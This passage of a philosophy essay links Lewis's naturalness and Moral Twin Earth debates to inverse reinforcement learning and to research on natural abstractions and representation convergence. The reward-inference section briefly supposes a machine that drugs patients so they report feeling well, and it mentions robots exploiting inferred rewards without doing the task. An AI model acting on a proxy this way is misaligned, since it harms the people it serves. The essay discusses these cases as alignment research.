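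On Moral Twin Earth, people use words like "right" and "wrong" to guide action, as we do, but apply them by different standards. Williams's *Normative Reference Magnets* describes two communities that differ in this way. People in Utilitas blame anyone who passes up the action that would produce the most pleasure. People in Kantopia blame anyone who acts in a way he could not will as a general law, which is roughly the test in Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative. A Kantopian says it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save many lives, and a visitor from Utilitas says it isn't. They seem to be disagreeing, whereas the two speakers who use the word "water" are not.

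Horgan and Timmons aimed their argument at Richard Boyd, who held that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it. In Utilitas, people's use of "wrong" is regulated by the property of failing to maximise pleasure. In Kantopia, it is regulated by the property of violating the categorical imperative. Boyd's theory therefore seems to imply that the word refers to different properties in the two communities, and that when a speaker from one calls an act wrong and a speaker from the other denies it, both can be right. They would not be disagreeing, just as two people in different places don't disagree when one says "it's raining here" and the other says "it isn't raining here".

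Väyrynen (2018) argues in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that Boyd's theory was never open to this objection, because it also contains an epistemic (knowledge-related) constraint on reference. Even if he is right, the objection would still count against a purely causal theory.

The argument also relies on our intuition that the two communities disagree. Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk this intuition in 2013, and Horgan and Timmons defended it in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Wisdom (2021) wrote in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth* that nobody had tried to test the argument's core assumption in nearly 30 years of replies.

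### One property for both communities

Van Roojen's *Knowing Enough to Disagree* (2006) and Dunaway and McPherson's *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem* (2016) use eligibility to explain the disagreement. If one moral property is much more eligible than its rivals, both communities can refer to it even though one often misapplies its word. Karl's word "gold" could likewise refer to gold even though he applied it to a lump of fool's gold.

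Suppose the people of Utilitas accept 100 moral sentences. All of them are true if "wrong" refers to failing to maximise pleasure, but only 70 are true if it refers to violating the categorical imperative. Suppose also that the Kantopians are right about morality, and that we can measure eligibility on the same scale as truth, with violating the categorical imperative scoring 60 and failing to maximise pleasure scoring 10. Violating the categorical imperative then has the higher total, 70 + 60 = 130 against 100 + 10 = 110, so people in Utilitas refer to the same property as the Kantopians and have 30 false beliefs about it.

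The result changes if their usage differs more widely. If violating the categorical imperative made only 40 of the sentences true, its total would be 100, and "wrong" in Utilitas would refer to failing to maximise pleasure. Dunaway and McPherson expect the difference in eligibility to be large enough to outweigh such differences in usage. We could guarantee this by giving eligibility so much weight that usage hardly mattered, but then it would be hard to explain how anyone could use "grue" to mean grue.

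We also need a reason to think that the moral property is more eligible than its rivals. Lewis measures a property's eligibility by the length of its definition in terms of fundamental physics, and this measure does not obviously give us such a reason. To define violating the categorical imperative in those terms, we would have to define people, intentions and general laws. A definition of failing to maximise pleasure would also be enormously long, but we have no reason to expect it to be longer.

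Dunaway and McPherson therefore drop this measure. They propose that the basic properties of any serious science are perfectly natural, and they count moral theory as a serious science. Their proposal shares some drawbacks with the view that biology has perfectly natural properties, and it also requires accepting that moral theorists discover objective similarities among actions.

Laura and François Schroeter had already raised a difficulty for solutions of this kind. If obeying conventional morality, satisfying preferences, promoting human flourishing and following the categorical imperative are all highly natural, naturalness won't help us choose among them. Dunaway and McPherson could answer that only one of these properties belongs to a serious science. Williams thinks the difficulty would remain, because some other science may have a basic property that people could mistake for a moral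 one.

He imagines a community of egoists who blame people for failing to maximise their own self-interest. Maximising self-interest might be a basic property in economics, psychology or the theory of prudence. If so, it is as eligible as the moral property, and it makes more of what the egoists say true. "Wrong" in their language would then refer to failing to maximise self-interest, so they would not disagree with us about what is wrong. Giving eligibility more weight would not avoid this result, since both properties are equally eligible.

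The egoists seem to disagree with us as much as the people of Utilitas do, whether or not economists need the concept of self-interest. This is a reason to doubt that the egoists are talking about something else, though one could accept that they are.

Van Roojen's version might avoid the problem, because he thinks eligibility depends on the discipline a person is engaged in. Self-interest could be highly eligible for people doing economics and much less eligible for people discussing morality. The Schroeters object that being engaged in a discipline seems to depend on what a person is thinking about. If so, we can't use the discipline to explain why a thought is about one property rather than another, which is what Lewis wanted to know.

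### What would make blame reasonable?

Williams explains the shared reference without assuming that the moral property is more natural than its rivals. On his theory, the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which she responds best to her reasons. He applies this theory to a concept's role in her thinking, that is, what leads her to apply the concept and what she does as a result.

As an example, Williams assumes that the role of the concept of wrongness is its connection with blame, and that an act is wrong if and only if it violates the categorical imperative. He thinks the argument would have the same form if we replaced either assumption.

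Suppose Sally has a concept, W, with this role. She judges that Harry's cheating in an exam was W, and this makes her blame him, since she doesn't think he had an excuse. She judges that his tactical voting was not W, and this stops her from blaming him for it. We can compare three properties that W might refer to:

- **Violating the categorical imperative.** On Williams's assumption, this is wrongness itself. It is reasonable for Sally to blame Harry for an unexcused wrong and not to blame him for something that wasn't wrong.
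- **Failing to maximise pleasure.** An act can do this without being wrong, so judging that Harry's act did it would not directly make blame reasonable.
- **Deceiving people out of self-interest.** Suppose every act of this kind is wrong. Sally would then have a reason to blame Harry for any act that she judged to be W. But she would be unreasonable to excuse him from blame whenever she judged that an act was not W, because it might have been wrong in some other way.

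Only wrongness makes sense of both patterns, so W refers to wrongness. This holds even if Sally is a convinced utilitarian. She infers from the lost pleasure that Harry's act was wrong, and blames him because she thinks it was wrong. Her moral theory is false, but if she reached it by careful reflection, both the inference and the blame can be reasonable.

The same result holds for everyone in Utilitas and for the egoists, provided that their concept has this connection with blame. If the utilitarians were right about morality, the argument would instead imply that everyone, including the Kantopians, was referring to failure to maximise pleasure. The argument explains how the communities can share a subject, but it doesn't establish which of them is right about it.

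On this theory, naturalness still counts against grue-like candidates for W, as it did for Karl's concept of green, because people generalise about what is wrong. But we can also reasonably generalise about failing to maximise pleasure or self-interest, so naturalness doesn't distinguish the moral property from these rivals.

### Where the argument from blame runs out

Williams has to assume that making sense of the connection with blame matters more than anything that might favour a different interpretation. He describes Suzy, for whom this assumption fails. Like Sally, Suzy blames people for acts she judges to be W. But she also automatically judges any act that fails to maximise pleasure to be W, without having considered any argument for this.

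If Suzy's concept W refers to wrongness, it is unreasonable for her to apply it in this way. If it refers to failing to maximise pleasure, her blame is unreasonable. Williams sees no principled way to choose, so he concludes that W does not determinately refer to wrongness. He therefore restricts his claim to people for whom the connection with blame is decisive. The restriction seems reasonable, since it is hard to say what Suzy is thinking about, but it means that sharing the role doesn't guarantee sharing the reference.

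Depraved moral codes are another difficult case. Williams imagines Sarpek, whose code values personal honour and who blames Theresa for an act of kindness. Sarpek's upbringing may have given him evidence so misleading that his moral belief and his blame are both reasonable. In that case, the argument applies to him as it does to Sally. If neither is reasonable, he may be more like Suzy.

Sarpek's belief might also be reasonable even though his blame is not, because kindness doesn't deserve blame whatever he thinks. Williams replies that Sarpek can't respond perfectly to all his reasons in this situation, and that reinterpreting his concept wouldn't help. So the best interpretation of Sarpek is still that he has beliefs about wrongness.

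The argument also assumes that everyone has reason to respond to wrongdoing, whatever their aims. Boyd and Peter Railton thought that moral reasons depend on aims deeply rooted in human nature. Williams says he could restrict the argument to people who have the relevant aim. Utilitarians and Kantians might share that aim, so the restricted argument could still explain how they disagree, but it would not cover someone without the aim.

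Much depends on whether interpretation should make people's beliefs true or make people reasonable. Dogramaci (2021) examines arguments by Gilbert Harman and Sharon Street that start from moral disagreement and use a principle of maximising true beliefs to reach relativism, as well as Williams's argument, which uses rationality to reach the opposite result. He criticises all of them, even though he wants to defend the common-sense view that there are moral facts.

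### What a person wants

Suppose one of these theories succeeds, so that "wrong" refers to violating the categorical imperative even in Utilitas. We would then know what makes the citizens' moral beliefs true, but not what the citizens want. A citizen may want to kill an innocent person when doing so would save many lives. An interpreter would expect her to refuse if he assumed that she wanted to avoid whatever her word "wrong" refers to. To predict what she will do, he needs to know what she believes is wrong, even if she is mistaken, and how much she cares about avoiding it.

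The same applies to "good". Suppose the word refers to whatever promotes everyone's well-being. Karl might sincerely agree that a world in which he is poor and strangers thrive is better than one in which he is rich and they suffer. His V could still give the first world a score of 4 and the second a score of 10. Mary might use "good" for the same property and score the worlds the other way round. So we can't work out from what the word refers to which scores are Karl's and which are Mary's.

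Judgements about what is good have some connection with motivation. Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism and Reference*, follows Ralph Wedgwood in holding that rationality requires people who make judgements with normative words to have certain motivations. But people can fail to do what rationality requires. Karl may judge that it would be good to give up smoking and have no desire to quit. He can also want a cup of coffee without judging whether it is good.

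Lewis's principle of charity connects values and desires more directly, because under it we presume that Karl wants what he ought to want. This presumption does not follow from the reference of "good" alone, and Karl's behaviour could count against it.

The distinction also suggests another explanation of Moral Twin Earth. Perhaps the two communities want people to do incompatible things, without disagreeing about any fact, like two passengers who say "let's turn left" and "let's turn right". They could then be in conflict even if "wrong" referred to different properties in their languages. This explanation works well when the communities have to decide together what to do, but it is less convincing when they argue about whether a king who died a thousand years ago acted wrongly, since neither can affect what he did.

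Even someone who knew all the relevant facts might still have to decide what to do. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) considers a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows what she ought to do both in our sense of "ought" and in the inhabitants' sense. If these are different actions, she still has to decide which to take.

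## Could a naturalness prior tell a learner what a person values?

We can't learn from the meanings of Karl's moral words which scores V gives to possible worlds, so we have to work out those scores largely from what he does. Economists have developed methods for this task under the heading of dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists have developed methods for it under the name of inverse reinforcement learning or reward inference. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust 2026) surveys both fields, which try to infer people's preferences from their choices over time on the assumption that those choices are rational.

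Knowing people's preferences helps us predict what they will do in new circumstances. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, so past sales are a poor guide to what drivers would do if the tax were much lower. Economists estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax, then used them to calculate the effects of other rates. In the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

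These methods face a version of Lewis's problem, because many sets of preferences can explain the same choices. A learner might try to solve it as Lewis did, by favouring natural hypotheses.

### Reward inference in Lewis's terms

In reward inference, a state is a situation the person can be in, and a reward function R gives a number to each action in each state. A policy specifies what the person does in every state. A planner is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. These terms correspond roughly to Lewis's:

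| Reward inference | Lewis's 1983 model |
|---|---|
| Reward function | V |
| The person's model of how the world works | C |
| Policy | What Karl would do after each stream of evidence |
| Planner | Maximising expected utility |
| A planner and reward that produce the policy | C and V that fit |

One difference is that V scores whole worlds, while R scores single steps. We can score a world by adding up the rewards in it, usually giving less weight to later ones.

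Another difference is that real people don't always do the same thing in the same state. Rawat and Rust explain how economists allow for this. They assume that Karl maximises his total reward, but that part of the reward, such as a passing mood, is hidden from the observer. With standard assumptions about the hidden part, the probability that he chooses action a is

exp(Q(a)/σ) / [sum of exp(Q(b)/σ) for every available action b],

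where Q(a) is the expected total reward of a, leaving out the hidden part at the moment of choice, and σ measures how much the hidden part varies.

Recall the apple, which Karl eats because eating has an expected utility of 8 and not eating has one of 6. If σ is 1, the probability that he eats it is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶), or about 0.88. The probability that he eats an apple on ten separate occasions like this is 0.88¹⁰, or about 0.28. This is the likelihood of the data on the ordinary interpretation. On the interpretation that gives him malicious beliefs and desires, the expected utilities are also 8 and 6, so the likelihood is also 0.28. Bayes's rule for comparing two hypotheses is

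odds after the data = odds before the data × ratio of the likelihoods.

The likelihood ratio here is 1, so the data leave the odds unchanged. If two hypotheses fit every possible stream of evidence equally well, the learner has to rely on its prior to choose between them.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result. If two reward functions lead to the same policy and the same sequences of events, no method that uses only those data can tell them apart. The standard way to construct such a pair is to choose any score Φ for states and define

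new reward = old reward + β × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where β is the discount applied to the next step. Over Karl's whole life, the added terms cancel, except for −Φ(first state), which doesn't depend on what he does. His choices therefore stay the same. If Φ is high for cafés, the new function rewards him for entering a café and penalises him for leaving, even if the old one was indifferent to cafés.

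Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that data from several environments can reduce this kind of ambiguity. Data from more environments would not reveal Karl's attitude to strangers if he couldn't observe strangers in any of them. His beliefs may be ambiguous too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from rewards to an agent's model of the world, and examines what an AI system might do in new conditions when its past behaviour is compatible with several such models.

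### Planners and rewards

So far we have assumed that we know Karl's planner. Lewis's simplified model makes the same assumption, since C and V fit Karl only if his behaviour maximises expected utility. But real people forget things and give in to temptation. If we allow for such failings, we have to infer the planner as well as the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much this leaves open. Suppose that Karl takes his umbrella when he sees dark clouds and leaves it at home when the sky is clear. All the following pairs produce this policy:

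| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses fairly sensible means to good outcomes | Staying dry is good, and carrying an umbrella is a slight nuisance |
| Produces Karl's policy whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Karl in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Karl in fact does, 0 for anything else |
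| Does the reverse of the sensible planner | Getting soaked is good, and carrying an umbrella is a slight pleasure |

The three middle pairs are degenerate because they only restate what Karl does. Under the last pair, he wants to get wet but is as bad at getting what he wants as we ordinarily think he is good at it.

Any reward function is compatible with Karl's behaviour, because the planner in the second row produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows Karl's whole policy, so further observation can't help. If a machine tries to act on Karl's behalf, then whatever it does, there is a compatible reward function by which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

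Preferring simple explanations gives the intended pair little advantage over the degenerate pairs or the reversed one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the simplest pair compatible with Karl's policy takes 1,000 bits. We can run this pair to obtain the policy, then add an instruction to follow the policy whatever the reward is. If these extra steps take 20 bits, the pair with no reward takes at most 1,020 bits, which is close to the minimum. The same reasoning applies to the other two degenerate pairs. Reversing both halves of the intended pair gives the reversed pair, so the two have similar lengths.

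This doesn't yet prove that a preference for simplicity would select a degenerate pair. A simplicity prior typically halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in its description, so a difference of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. If the shortest description of Karl's behaviour consisted of his real planner and reward, every degenerate pair might take more bits to describe.

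Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one, mainly because it has to record exactly how irrational people are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of their planner would include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so any division of a policy into planner and reward contains information that is not in the policy.

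These considerations make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it. The reversed pair is a better-established problem for simplicity. An instruction to maximise is about as long as one to minimise, so simplicity gives us little reason to think that Karl wants to stay dry rather than get wet.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures. Counting a program's running time does not exclude the degenerate pairs. Limiting only the complexity of the reward does not exclude them either, since a reward of 0 for everything is as simple as possible. Limiting only the complexity of the planner also fails, since choosing the highest immediate reward is a very simple plan.

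Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which it can't derive from behaviour. Lewis's Rationalization Principle is one such assumption. It excludes the interpretation that reverses both Karl's desires and how he acts on them, because those desires would give him reasons against nearly everything he does.

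But it does not rule out every reversal of his desires. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker with Bob and stays in with a hand that only one possible hand can beat. She may want the money and calculate from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confident play that he has the one better hand. The two possible rewards are exact opposites, but she is rational on both accounts. We could find out more by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, though we would still need assumptions to interpret what we saw.

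### What later work has added

Several researchers have tried to supply the missing information. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) discusses a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner should conclude that she misjudged how long the paper would take, not that she wanted to lose sleep over a deadline she would miss.

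Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's planners from data, assuming that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That alone does not exclude the reversed pair, because someone could consistently do the opposite of what would satisfy her desires. So they also either assumed that people are close to rational or gave the learner the true reward for some tasks. They tested the methods on simulated agents moving around a grid. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network they used to represent planning introduced errors that far outweighed the benefit.

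One could instead assume a planner and accept that it will be slightly wrong. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate. But many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then after 30 days would rather take $100 immediately than wait another day for $110. Skalse and Abate think we will never have a planner free of such errors, so they work out which errors the standard methods can tolerate. They cite experiments in which making the planner more accurate also made the inferred reward more accurate. But *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that in some settings arbitrarily small errors about the planner can lead to almost arbitrarily large errors about the reward.

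Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. They train it on many tasks for which they have both examples of behaviour and the true reward. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal. In the demonstrations, the arm only reached towards the goal, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards still closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true rewards. Robots that imitated the demonstrations made no progress.

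In another test, the demonstrators reached for the wrong place, in the most extreme case the mirror image of the goal. The network could learn to correct for this because the training data included the true goals. This is these studies' best answer to the problem of the reversed pair, but it relies on knowing the true reward in other cases. The simulator provided those rewards, but nobody has a list of what people really value. The method also requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training data. When the reward data did not cover everything a robot might do, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit without doing the task.

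All these approaches add information that is not in the behaviour, and a prior favouring natural hypotheses would do the same.

### A prior based on naturalness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes inference beyond one's evidence among the topics to which philosophers have applied naturalness. We can turn this idea into a prior by adapting Lewis's remedy for laws of nature, which was to compare theories in a privileged vocabulary. Let h be a hypothesis about Karl, and let L(h) be the number of bits in its shortest description in that vocabulary. A naturalness prior then sets

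P(h) proportional to 2^(−L(h)).

Suppose Karl is a nurse, and a learner considers two hypotheses about his values. On one, he values people faring well, and on the other, he values people reporting that they fare well. The learner has only seen cases in which patients reported faring well if and only if they did, so both hypotheses fit its data equally well. Suppose that the hypothesis about faring well takes 40 bits and the one about reports takes 30. The odds in favour of reports are then

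2^(−30) / 2^(−40) = 2^10 = 1,024 to 1.

If these are the only two hypotheses, the learner becomes 99.9 per cent certain that Karl values reports. A machine that acted on this conclusion might give his patients a drug whose only effect was to make them say they felt well.

New evidence could correct the mistake. Suppose the learner sees Karl do something that is twice as likely if he values people faring well, such as checking on a patient who insists that she is fine. Ten independent observations like this would make the odds even, and twenty would make them 1,024 to 1 in favour of faring well.

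It may seem odd that the description of the reports is shorter. But a learner could describe a report as a pattern of sounds or ticks on a form, without having any concept of faring well. To describe faring well, it might have to mention health, friendship, freedom from pain and much else. If the vocabulary already contained a short term for faring well, the order could change:

| | Terms for observable behaviour | Terms for human concepts |
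|---|---|---|
| "People" | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| "Fare well" | 30 bits | 8 bits |
| "Report faring well" | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| **People fare well** | **40 bits** | **18 bits** |
| **People report faring well** | **30 bits** | **30 bits** |

In the second vocabulary, "report" takes 12 bits and "faring well" takes 8. The hypothesis about faring well is now 12 bits shorter than its rival, so the odds are 2^12, or 4,096 to 1, in its favour, even though Karl and the data are the same as before.

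Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this weakness in their own measure. The complexities that two programming languages assign to the same thing differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, but this constant can be as large as we like. We could design a language in which the program for the intended planner and reward is the single symbol "0". Enough evidence favouring one hypothesis over another will outweigh any constant, but when both fit all possible evidence equally well, no evidence can outweigh the effect of the choice of language.

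### Which vocabulary should the learner use?

A general argument for simplicity would not settle which vocabulary to use. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) criticises appeals to Occam's razor for leaving the meaning of "simplicity" unclear. It quotes an argument by Tom Sterkenburg, based on statistical learning theory, that justifies a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. Roughly, learners who choose from a restricted set of hypotheses are less likely to mistake accidents in their data for patterns, so they make better predictions. This is a good reason to avoid needlessly complicated hypotheses, but it is no reason to prefer one of two hypotheses that make the same predictions.

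Lewis would have written the definitions in the vocabulary of physics, which has the advantage that neither the learner nor its designer chooses which properties are natural. But we have no reason to expect that faring well has a shorter physical definition than reporting that one is faring well. The definitions would also be so long that a small relative difference in length would have an enormous effect on the odds. If one took 12,100 bits and the other 12,000, the odds would favor the shorter by 2^100 to 1, or about 10^30 to 1. We would need 100 observations like those of Karl checking on his patient to make the odds even.

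The learner could instead give short descriptions to whatever terms best help it predict the world. It would probably have short terms for people, hunger and promises, since these help with many predictions. It might also have one for faring well, because people who fare well behave differently from people who don't. But which terms are useful depends on what the learner has to predict. If most of its data came from questionnaires, it would need short terms for answers more than for health. If it only had to predict what Karl does, it would need to know his policy but wouldn't need to split that policy into a planner and a reward.

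A vocabulary of human concepts seems best suited to finding human values, because people often have short words for what they care about. But they also have short words for things like fame and revenge, so this vocabulary wouldn't always favour the right hypothesis. If a designer supplied the concepts, the learner's answer would depend partly on the designer's judgement about which ones matter. The answer would also depend on whose language we used, as it did when Williams measured eligibility in English.

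Human concepts might do more to help the learner choose a planner. People have words for mistakes, temptation and forgetfulness, and often agree about when to apply them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share normative assumptions. A learner that acquired these concepts could describe the student as having underestimated how long her paper would take. It would still have to assume that people mostly pursue what they want, because the reversed pair could explain the student's behaviour just as well.

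### A constraint and a bet

Even with the right vocabulary, a naturalness prior would differ from Lewis's presumption. For Lewis, a content's naturalness is part of what makes it the correct one to assign, whereas a learner uses the prior to guess which hypothesis is true after seeing only some of the facts about Karl.

Suppose Karl would refuse to give his patients the drug that makes them say they feel well. This fact belongs to P even if nobody ever offers him the drug. So the hypothesis that he values only reports doesn't fit P as a whole, and we don't need naturalness to exclude it. But if the learner has never seen Karl respond to such an offer, both hypotheses fit its data, and its prior favours the wrong one by 1,024 to 1. Lewis's theory implies that the learner has made a mistake, because the rest of P determines what Karl values.

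But if two interpretations fit all of P and are equally good except in naturalness, the more natural one is correct on Lewis's theory. A learner that ranked hypotheses by exactly the same standard would therefore get such cases right.

Lewis's theory therefore gives the bet some support, because if the contents of people's attitudes tend to be natural, a learner has reason to expect natural ones. But L might not measure what Lewis meant by eligibility. The formula also gives each bit exactly the same weight as evidence that doubles the odds, whereas Lewis was vague about how to weigh naturalness against other considerations. Naturalness is also only one part of charity, so a prior based on it alone leaves out the presumption that Karl has roughly our basic values.

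Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises even when the learner has complete information about what Karl would do. Lewis has a more direct answer. If desires are by definition states that tend to make people act so as to satisfy them, then the reversed pair doesn't describe desires Karl could have had. But a learner won't reject the pair unless its designer builds in this principle about desire or it acquires the principle some other way.

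### How much could the prior contribute?

The best case for a naturalness prior is that it could make gruesome hypotheses very improbable, so that we can use other evidence to choose among the rest. If the desire about Mondays takes 25 more bits to describe than the desire for a long life, it starts out 2^25, or about 34 million, times less probable. We can understand the remaining rivals, such as wanting people to fare well or wanting them to report that they do, and look for evidence about them.

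Some of that evidence could come from pooling data on many people. If most people share a planner, the learner can study it in many situations and distinguish a widespread bias from one person's unusual desire. Psychologists have measured some biases, so a designer could tell the learner that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take. The learner could then attribute the student's missed deadline to a mistake.

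Speech could help too, but only if we make assumptions about it. The reversed pair explains everything Karl does, including what he says. If he wants to get soaked and always does the opposite of what would satisfy him, he might well say "I want to stay dry." Lewis's Principle of Truthfulness lets us treat this statement as evidence that he wants to stay dry. If people are mostly truthful and know what they want, their statements could provide the known rewards that Schwarzer and colleagues' method requires. Schwarzer and colleagues call learning from estimated rewards, such as those based on people's stated preferences, an important open problem.

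Speech is less useful for deciding whether Karl values people faring well or only their favourable reports. If the learner's only information about how people are faring is what they say, a reward for favourable reports will match that information perfectly, even when the reports are wrong. The learner needs cases in which people's reports are wrong and Karl knows it. For example, a patient might thank him and go home, and he might later hear that she had been hiding her pain. If he goes to see her, this is evidence that he cares about more than what she told him.

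## Do trained AI systems form the categories people use?

A naturalness prior can favour the right hypothesis about Karl's values only if the learner has short terms for what people care about. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), has suggested that learners will acquire many human concepts without a designer's help. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learners in the same environment will settle on roughly the same summaries of it.

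### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one learner can be sure of sharing a summary with another. A latent is something a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. One of their examples is the bias of a die, which we can estimate from either of two batches of 500 rolls. A coin works the same way. Suppose Karl has a bent coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and he flips it 500 times in the morning and 500 times in the evening. The coin's bias is a natural latent because it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

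- Mediation: once we know the bias, the morning's flips don't help us predict the evening's.
- Redundancy: we can work out the bias from either batch alone. With 500 flips, the estimate is typically off by about two percentage points.

Other summaries of the flips meet only one of the conditions:

| Summary | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Nearly |
| Which side came up more often in the morning | No | Nearly |
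| The complete record of the morning's flips | Yes | No |

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both batches, and each uses a summary that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee her summary is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If we can work out her summary from either batch alone, it is something the two batches have in common, and Bob's summary has to account for everything they have in common. Conversely, Bob might use the complete record of the morning's flips as his summary, or the evening's. Alice's summary is guaranteed to be a function of his in both cases only if we can work it out from either record alone, which is the redundancy condition.

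The theorem allows for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin that could have any bias. Someone who has seen the second batch has, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The theorem then implies that someone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's more common side.

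Unlike Lewis's measure of naturalness, this test doesn't depend on how long a definition is in the language of physics. We can measure the temperature of a gas from any sizeable portion of it, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one portion by examining another some distance away. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent, however many symbols we need to define it in terms of particles. The result depends only on the learner's predictions and how it divides up its observations, not on its initial vocabulary.

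But a natural latent doesn't always exist. Two brothers' heights are alike because of their genes and upbringing, but nobody could work out those causes from one brother's height, so the heights have no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell argue only informally that learners will tend to use natural latents where they do exist. A natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation, which suits a learner with limited memory. A learner can also still recover it when some of the data are missing.

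The theorem also doesn't determine how a learner encodes the summary. Bob could store the coin's bias in a scrambled code, in which 70 per cent is written as 12 and 71 per cent as 88. His code number meets both conditions just as well as the bias does, because each number can be worked out from the other. Natural latents therefore identify what information two learners share, but they give no reason to prefer the plain code to the scrambled one, whereas Lewis's naturalness was meant to give a reason to prefer green to grue.

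### Do networks agree about what is similar?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a single statistical model of reality. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Two inputs are close together if their lists are similar. Among 78 vision networks, Huh and colleagues found that those that performed better on a standard set of tasks had representations more like one another's.

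Huh and colleagues then compared vision networks with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found its nearest neighbours in the vision network and the nearest neighbours of its caption in the language model, then measured the fraction of items that appeared on both lists. The overlap was larger for better language models. But the highest score was about 0.16, which means that two lists of ten would share between one and two items on average. In a collection of 1,024 items, chance alone would give a score of about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

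In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the size of the networks had inflated some of the scores for similarity between them. Longer lists of numbers look more alike by chance, and networks with more layers offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. For a common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its score fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of whether items had the same neighbours in both networks, the correlation stayed near 0.85, though the distances between neighbours did not match.

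Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging only on local relationships. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that Gröger and colleagues had compared local agreement about which items belong together with global agreement about distances. Its own analysis instead joins all the items in a collection into a single tree, with links of the shortest possible total length. More capable networks generally agree more about which links belong in the tree, but much less about how long the links are. So the convergence extends beyond each item's immediate neighbours.

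The agreement between vision networks and language models may still be coarse. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have a few other vehicles as its nearest neighbours because nothing more similar is available. In a larger one, a vision network might place the photograph nearest to cars in the same pose, while a language model places its caption nearest to captions about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the agreement between a vision network and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language stayed stable when the nearest 1 per cent of the collection counted as neighbours, so the networks seem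 to share broad categories but divide them up differently. Longer captions raised agreement only up to a point, and recent language models that were better at reasoning did not agree more with vision networks.

Text models agree with one another in finer detail. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to translate one text model's representations into another's without giving it any text that both models had processed. For one pair of models, the translated representation was closest to the correct one, out of 8,192 candidates, for 93 per cent of texts similar to the training data but only 12 per cent of hospital records. Twelve per cent is still about a thousand times better than chance, but the drop suggests that the translation does not work equally well for every subject.

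There is also some evidence that models agree with people. Huh and colleagues reproduced a finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours by similarity in much the way people perceive them. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if the convergence extends to brains, larger models and those trained on images as well as text should match recordings of brain activity more closely.

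### Similar groupings and shared concepts

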